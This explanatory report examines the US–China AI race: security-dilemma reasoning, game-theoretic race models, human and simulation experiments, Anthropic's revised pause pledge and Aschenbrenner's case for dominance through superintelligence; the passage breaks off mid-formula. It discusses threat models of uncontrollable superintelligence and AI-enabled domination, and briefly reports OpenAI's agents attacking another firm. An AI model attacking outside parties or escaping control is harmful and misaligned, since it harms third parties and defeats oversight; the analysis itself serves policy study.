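# National security competition and the race to build powerful AI: the incentives, and what a leading developer could do with its lead

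## Who is competing, for what, and why rivals fear falling behind

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Private companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Governments take an interest because they expect advanced AI to add to economic and military strength, and because they fear that a rival with much better AI could outproduce them, break into their networks, or perhaps disarm them. Scholars dispute almost every part of this picture, including whether the two countries are in a race at all. Either way, officials and company heads give this fear as a reason for building fast.

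### What the competitors are trying to build

The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers first train a large neural network on vast amounts of internet text, then train it by trial and error on harder and harder problems, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage explains in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Both stages require compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

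Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* points out that neither has an agreed threshold. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan across many domains, and she expects it in 15 to 30 years. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe define it as a highly autonomous system that matches people at most economically valuable work, and assume it could come in the early to mid-2030s. Brundage does not rely on the term, and predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The three forecasts differ partly because of disagreement about the technology and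 partly because they are about different things.

A change in American official usage has made claims about who leads in AI harder to interpret. In September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force, as the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV reported in *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*. An American official who says the country leads in superintelligence may therefore be referring to ordinary AI such as chatbots.

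An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI helps with engineering and research, the next system is better at that work, and so on, with further loops possible in chip design and manufacturing. They think AI coding agents may already show the early stages, but also note sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which intelligence cannot make instant. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements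 on the subject.

Such an explosion might give a developer a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he meant an advantage in technology and other resources that would let its holder achieve complete world domination if it chose. A state could have the best AI in the world, grow rich on it and win most of its disputes without coming close to that level of advantage.

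### The companies and the governments behind them

In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, they are technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, along with a handful of start-ups, the best known being DeepSeek and Zhipu. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, but Chinese models trail American ones by only about six months. Most of the Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which wins them users everywhere but makes it hard to earn money.

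States are these companies' customers, protectors and regulators. Vaynman and Volpe mention that in November 2024 Anthropic announced it had put a model into a Top Secret environment to help the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile evaluate risks. Washington protects the companies by restricting China's access to high-end chips, although it licenses some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 processors, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports ("SI" is the new official word for AI). The United States has so far been a rather hesitant regulator, and Trump has declared that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. After he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, his Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains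 the agreement.

By late 2026 the companies were selling systems that mattered to national security. In November OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which by the company's figures completes 89.3% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer as a person would. Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, went only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers through a security product, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). New models were also arriving quickly. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted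 12 from the four American companies between 7 October and 18 November.

None of this amounts to superintelligence as defined above. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that capabilities are "spiky". He regards the best systems as already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways, but still lacking in aspects of common sense. He thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts estimated an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though estimated dates have moved earlier quickly since then.

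### Why states that want only safety end up competing

Even if neither of two states, A and B, wants to attack the other, A may start a large AI programme because B might start one. B can see the programme but not the motive, and a programme that would protect A could also be used to threaten B. So B starts its own, which A takes as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis analysed this problem, called the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains in discussing his argument, states with compatible goals can therefore still end up in competition and even at war.

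An example with invented numbers shows how little suspicion it can take to make a state build. Suppose states A and B each value mutual restraint at 3, building alone at 2 (the state is safe but has paid for the programme), building alongside the rival at 1, and holding back while the rival builds at 0. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is building, then holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) to A and building is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below 1/2. Now suppose A believes that being left behind means domination, and scores it at −6 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, which is better than building only if *p* is below 1/8. A values the other outcomes as it did before, but because it now thinks losing would be worse, a smaller suspicion is enough to make it build.

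The example depends on both states preferring mutual restraint to any other outcome. A state that prefers winning to mutual restraint will build powerful AI regardless of what it believes about its rival, so reassurance won't stop it. Much of the disagreement about China and the United States is over which of these preferences each country has. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep announcing that a race is under way.

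Jervis held that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons, while others think countermeasures would keep pace.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. They observe that an algorithm for running supply chains can also coordinate a swarm of drones, and they contrast AI with nuclear power. States let inspectors into reactors partly because the visits reveal little about their conventional forces. To be sure that an AI model had no military use, an inspector would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the state deploys the model, which would expose industrial and military secrets. Even a state that was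 honest about its intentions would therefore have good reason to refuse.

AI capability is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas AI progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, as Kreps notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Tests of released models give some idea of who is ahead, but they can't show what a rival has not released or how much the tests miss. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Her contacts still worried about a hidden Chinese advantage, even though evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the previous year. Better measurement would help less than one might hope if the people using it don't know how large a lead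 would satisfy them.

Rivals also fear falling behind because progress could be sudden. A state that falls behind in shipbuilding has years to notice and respond. If an intelligence explosion is possible, though, a lead of a few months could become enormous before a rival reacts, so even a small lead is frightening and states have reason to act early. Vaynman and Volpe instead assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and they think anyone who did get ahead would be too unsure of how large or lasting the lead was to gamble on it. The gap between American and Chinese models has so far been narrow, as they assume, but there has been no intelligence explosion yet, and the fear is about what would happen once one begins.

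Such fear can do damage even if it is mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and that the American government has relatively little influence on those beliefs compared with companies that promote the technology to attract investment. Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so she draws the unusual conclusion that faster development might ease tensions if rivals could observe it. Her argument assumes a fair amount of openness, such as published evaluations and visible use of compute, but the dilemma she describes gives each side a motive to withhold that information.

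### Whose lead, and over whom?

In this report, a lead is the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next, unless another measure is given. People who talk about "the lead" in AI can mean several different things, and they switch between meanings mid-argument without saying so.

People who talk about a lead in AI usually mean one state's lead over rival states. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). The question is whether a government could use such a lead to gain power over other governments before they caught up or struck back. Even if its country had the best model, ministries and armed forces would still have to get access to it and put it to use before rivals could counter it.

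A company's lead over its rivals is much more fragile than the American lead over China. When Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one independent index in November 2026, PYMNTS reported that the frontier had "changed hands again". Later that month, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models identical scores. The United States can therefore be half a year ahead of China while no American company is securely ahead of the next. An executive who warns against losing the lead may be talking about China, even though a competitor in the same city could overtake the company by next month. This commercial competition raises the question of how much testing a company will do when a delay of weeks could lose it first place.

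The least discussed lead is the one a company could hold over its own country's armed forces. A developer has its newest model before any customer does, and it decides who gets the full version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic with Mythos 5.2. If such systems one day conferred real military power, a private firm would have that power first. It is unclear whether the state could supervise the firm or compel it to hand the system over, or whether the people who run the firm could use the system against the state. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that even if the companies learn to control superintelligence, they will have created the greatest concentration of power in history, in the hands of very few people. Mueller notes that Washington has only limited influence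 over its AI industry, and that the companies could well resist costly measures to protect their data centres from foreign attack. Such resistance would fall well short of defying an army, but the possibility is evidence that the interests of the company and the state already diverge on a matter of national defence.

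## How rivalry pushes developers to build faster and take more risk

Rivalry can push developers to build faster even when everyone involved would rather go slowly. The strength of this pressure, and whether promises can relieve it, depend on how attractive each side finds racing while the others hold back, compared with everyone holding back.

### Two payoff tables

This table sets out the earlier example of states A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell, then B's.

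| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If B builds, A does better by building (1 rather than 0). Both states holding back and both building are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

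Now suppose that building alone is worth 4 instead of 2.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

A state's beliefs about the danger can change which of the two tables describes its choice. Suppose a state building alone gets 4 if its AI works and 0 if it causes a disaster, which happens with probability *d*. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 3 from joint restraint only if *d* is below 1/4. If A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 50%, A will build whatever B does. B would have preferred joint restraint but builds because A is building, so one state's low estimate of the risk is enough to start the race.

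In a stag hunt, reassuring each state that its rival will hold back can be enough to prevent a race, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement would have to make cheating less attractive than complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states could do this when they think their survival is at stake. It also argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (which it calls a "trust dilemma"), because racing is so dangerous that both states would be better off holding back.

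*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, instead treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival country over drones that can kill without human confirmation. If both countries accept limits, they keep rough military parity, but the minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to the limits, which wins a decisive edge in the air. Both works may be right about their own cases, because a drone fleet that works as designed mostly endangers other people, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would also endanger its builder.

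### A race in which caution costs speed

In the tables, a state can only build or not build. Most developers have already decided to build, but they keep having to choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e*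 = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ, a lead measured here in capability, not time. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by dropping enough precautions to close the gap, which means going just below *s* − Δ. Its project then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what the gamble is worth. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* when that happens, so conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gambles if

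*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake. Its safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get by conceding. Raising enmity to 1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and increases the chance of disaster to 80%. A lead of 0.5 would make the race completely safe at enmity of 0.5, but would leave a 50% chance of disaster at enmity of 1.

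None of this risk changes who wins, because the leader wins in every one of these cases and would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution. The leader cuts corners only because, if it didn't, the follower would cut corners and win.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over teams' possible capabilities, drawing each at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions, so the race is safer. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

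| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete. At enmity 0.5 and µ of 4, for instance, the formulas give a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five.

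Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper points out that AI researchers are in roughly this position, because they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes dangerous risks only when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the teams are weak. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge when skill matters a lot (a large µ), but the order can reverse when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% under public knowledge and 78% under private knowledge.

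Two rivals who discover that they are nearly tied may become more reckless. These results count against Sarah Kreps's hope, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that rivals who can observe each other's progress will be calmer.

### Adding luck and the chance to catch up

In that model the higher score always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states and let the weaker one win sometimes. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

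exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the model reduces to the earlier formula, lead divided by enmity.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when the decisiveness parameter, *m*, is about 6. Below that, states that find they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra recklessness of states that find they are close. A race in which an intelligence explosion could turn a few weeks' lead into dominance would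 be highly decisive, so openness could do harm. Openness looks better if AI keeps spreading to rivals within months.

The race for intercontinental missiles is one of four historical cases used to illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a country can build more weapons because it falsely believes it is behind. It is weaker evidence for the model's central claim, since building more missiles is different from building them with fewer precautions.

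They also consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because a state's own caution protects it less when its rival's carelessness can also harm it. This matters for AI because a company can have a serious accident during testing without winning the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the model. Each state learns about the technology as the race goes on, and in every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1.

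In the earlier model of two teams with known capabilities, a closer race is always more dangerous. The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that this holds only if the rivals are moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, because the laggard then doesn't deploy anything risky unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its current capability, it deploys something risky even while behind. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating and those far behind give up, but one who is slightly behind may cut a corner. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises Stafford and colleagues' model as a warning about closely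 matched competitors and omits the conditions under which a close race is safer.

It is therefore hard to say whether a longer American lead over China would make the race safer. In this model, a laggard is dangerous when it has good AI models and strongly fears losing, and the risk could be reduced either by pushing it further behind or by letting it catch up. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manage the gap and think it may be better to reduce enmity, which never makes things worse in their model.

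They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Above 17% there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above about 20% there is one in which the leader waits as well. Reducing the risk from just over 17% to just under it would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements help once states are deploying anyway. The example is a best case, because when the model allows several outcomes, the paper reports the one with the lowest risk.

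In all three of these models, the rivals cannot bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022) allow bargaining in *The IAEA Solution* and find that the two sides can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for winning are high, whether this works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

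### What the results depend on

All the formal race models above assume that one side wins. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity in the model's sense is close to zero, even between bitter rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.1, the leader in the two-team model takes every precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a state has little reason to cut corners on the next generation of fighter jets, because losing that race would harm it only a little. The pressure on AI developers therefore depends on whether being first would bring lasting power, or on whether they believe it would.

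The models also assume that safety slows development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each point of safety lowers a developer's score by one point. If it lowered the score by only half a point, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. In practice, the slowdown probably varies a lot from one precaution to another. Training an AI model to follow instructions reliably makes it a better product, so competition may even encourage it. Holding back a finished model for three months of testing gives the developer almost no competitive benefit to offset the delay.

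The final two assumptions are that a disaster harms everyone and that everyone agrees on how likely it is. The first assumption matters less than one might expect, since Stafford and colleagues get the same main results when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. The second matters more, because a developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe will take the risk even if it has no rivals. Some of the danger that people blame on racing may therefore come from overconfidence, which a truce between rivals would not remove.

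### What people do when they play the race out

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple AI race game for money. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, someone in the 90% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance.

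Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis of 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had done so. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

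The payoffs also strongly favoured risk. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models playing the same game, choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 more per round whatever the opponent did, and two Unsafe players earned 2.0 each while two Safe players earned 1.0 each. The only reason for restraint was therefore the setback at the end. Because every pair was competing, the experiment can't show how much risk the same people would have taken without a rival. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness, which is a problem for any developer that hopes to set a good example while others rush.

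Role-playing games are much less controlled but closer to the real situation. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

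In the games, the companies generally ended up racing each other. Company teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination, but cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it, through nationalisation or public-private partnerships, and players often deceived each other even after signing agreements.

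The games also cast doubt on the formal models' assumption that the race has a single winner, because teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. The games still weren't peaceful, and the facilitators became considerably more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as the years went on.

These findings come from the recollections of three lead facilitators, which an independent party collected through structured questioning. They don't measure how often each behavior occurred. The designers also wanted to teach players about catastrophic risk and built the game around race-like conditions, so it is unsurprising that players raced. Behavior that the rules did not obviously dictate is more informative, such as company teams telling governments one thing about safety and doing another. Players who ordered strikes also had much less to lose than a real president would.

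### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition is already making AI companies cut corners. Anthropic gave one of the clearer signs of competitive pressure when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

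This is close to the rule in the two-team model, where how safely the leader builds depends on the size of its lead. A company far ahead can stop for a few months and still be first when it resumes, but one level with its rivals would lose its place by stopping, and might not make the world any safer if the others carried on.

The change is better evidence of commercial pressure than of military pressure. The condition is about competitors, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies that sell to the same customers, so they are the main reason it might lack a significant lead. This pressure would exist without any request from the Pentagon, and even if China had no AI industry. Fear of China could still matter indirectly, for example by making the American government less willing to order all its companies to slow down together.

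Anthropic's new policy shows what the company was no longer willing to guarantee, but it doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a test or released a model it thought unsafe. A developer can still pause in a close race. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it did so after its own agents had attacked another firm, whereas a pledge is meant to bind a developer before anything has gone wrong, when the drawbacks of stopping are obvious and the benefits are still disputed.

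## The case for reaching superintelligence first

American officials often say that their country must be first in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for this at much greater length in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024 after OpenAI fired him from his research job. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will be able to dominate everyone else, that a dictatorship with this power might never fall, and that the United States therefore has to win by a wide margin. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He stood to gain if investors shared his expectations, which is a reason to examine his premises closely but doesn't make them false.

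*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and finds parts of it in other people's writing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage. The doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner about everything except control would expect whoever builds it first to lose along with everyone else.

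### From better AI to better weapons

Aschenbrenner expects AI that does AI research to produce superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an Effective Altruism Forum outline of his series. Whoever owned the superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best humans, and could put many of them to work on weapons. He thinks they could make a century's worth of military progress in under ten years.

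Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what such a lead would be worth. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

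Applying this to AI requires converting years of AI lead into years of weapons lead. If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of weapons development, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. But six months, roughly the current American lead over China, would be worth only five years. Aschenbrenner says a lead of months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because one side's AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. That AI could use abilities such as hacking immediately, without waiting for anyone to build new weapons.

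The Gulf War also shows the value of weapons that an army already owns and knows how to use. The coalition countries had spent decades buying their equipment and training with it, and they bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks before the ground war began. A government whose AI had just designed a better tank would not yet have built it in large numbers or trained crews to use it. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would automate factories too. That might be true, but it is a further assumption about robots and supply chains rather than intelligence.

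There is some evidence on the first link in the chain, from AI research to much better AI, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews. The main quantity is the return to research effort, *r*. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each advance also makes the next one harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra workers outweigh the extra difficulty and progress speeds up. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

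Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a new model can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and useful data may run short. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. They want governments to make companies report the figures needed to settle the question, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

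Nobody has comparable data on the later links. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 expert survey mentioned earlier, more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is a fair summary of expert opinion, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long it takes to equip an army.

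The advantage of reaching superintelligence first also depends on how far behind rivals are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that advanced AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a rival with today's AI without giving it one over a rival that is slightly behind. The loser of a close race would have an AI almost as good as the winner's, whereas proponents of racing often compare a superintelligence with a present-day army.

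### Weapons and cyber operations

The most direct way for a state that is well ahead to dominate others would be to build weapons they cannot match. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones, millions of missile interceptors, and engineered diseases for which only the attacker has the cure. He thinks the advantage would be great enough to disarm even a nuclear power. Except perhaps for the diseases, these weapons would require manufacturing on a huge scale, and rivals could detect much of it in advance.

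Cyber operations would be faster because the attacker wouldn't have to build anything. A superhuman hacker might shut down an enemy's communications and weapons, or feed its commanders false information about the battlefield. Chan and colleagues say a modest military lead could become decisive in cyberspace. They also point out that defenders can improve software at the speed of AI, which they can't do with vaccines. A rival with good AI could therefore find and fix flaws in its own software while the leader was looking for them. Cyber dominance is most plausible against a state that has poor AI or is slow to use what it has.

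The leader might not need to attack. In the version of the doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, it could threaten force to make every other country close its AI programme, and nobody could then catch up.

### Why the winner and the margin matter

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would end that dependence. A ruler could have an army of perfectly obedient robots, and AI that watched every citizen and reliably detected lies, so there would be no more coups or popular revolts. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use this power to make its rule permanent. He prefers a democratic winner because he doesn't claim to know which values are right, and wants people to be able to go on correcting their mistakes.

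An elected leader with the same robots would also be very hard to remove. Aschenbrenner accepts that the temptation would be terrible for anyone, but hopes the American constitution will contain it. His argument therefore depends on American checks on power surviving a technology that he expects to remove the checks on dictators.

He also wants a wide lead for safety reasons. Suppose that halfway through an intelligence explosion a developer finds it needs six months to make sure its systems are under control. With a two-year lead, it can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, pausing would put it four months behind, so it probably won't pause. This fits the two-team model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The argument doesn't show that a leader would use its lead for safety, or that a country could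 build a two-year lead without first taking the safety shortcuts it hopes to avoid later.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty, another possible way to buy time, would be too easy to break. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could give one side a decisive advantage. The argument for racing also assumes that a few months' lead is decisive. If it is not, there is less reason to race and a treaty would be easier to keep.

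Aschenbrenner's alternative is for the United States to offer China a deal once it is clearly going to win. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. China would have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequences. The offer would also come when China had the most reason to attack, because it could see that it was going to lose. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to avoid such an attack, and says the incentive to strike first will be "tremendous", at least initially.

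### Outgrowing rivals without a war

A country might also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without having to attack anyone or break any international rule. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he describes as speculative, written for the research organisation Forethought.

Fast growth alone does not widen a lead in percentage terms. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one is a year ahead, it stays 3% bigger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Aschenbrenner's suggestion that AI could bring growth of 30% a year or more, and a scenario from the economists Korinek and Suh in which growth settles at 18%. Steady growth of 18% would transform the world, but a one-year lead would still make the leader only 18% bigger.

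To pull away, the leader needs growth that speeds up as its economy gets larger. Davidson thinks AGI could cause this because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it gives output at time *t* of

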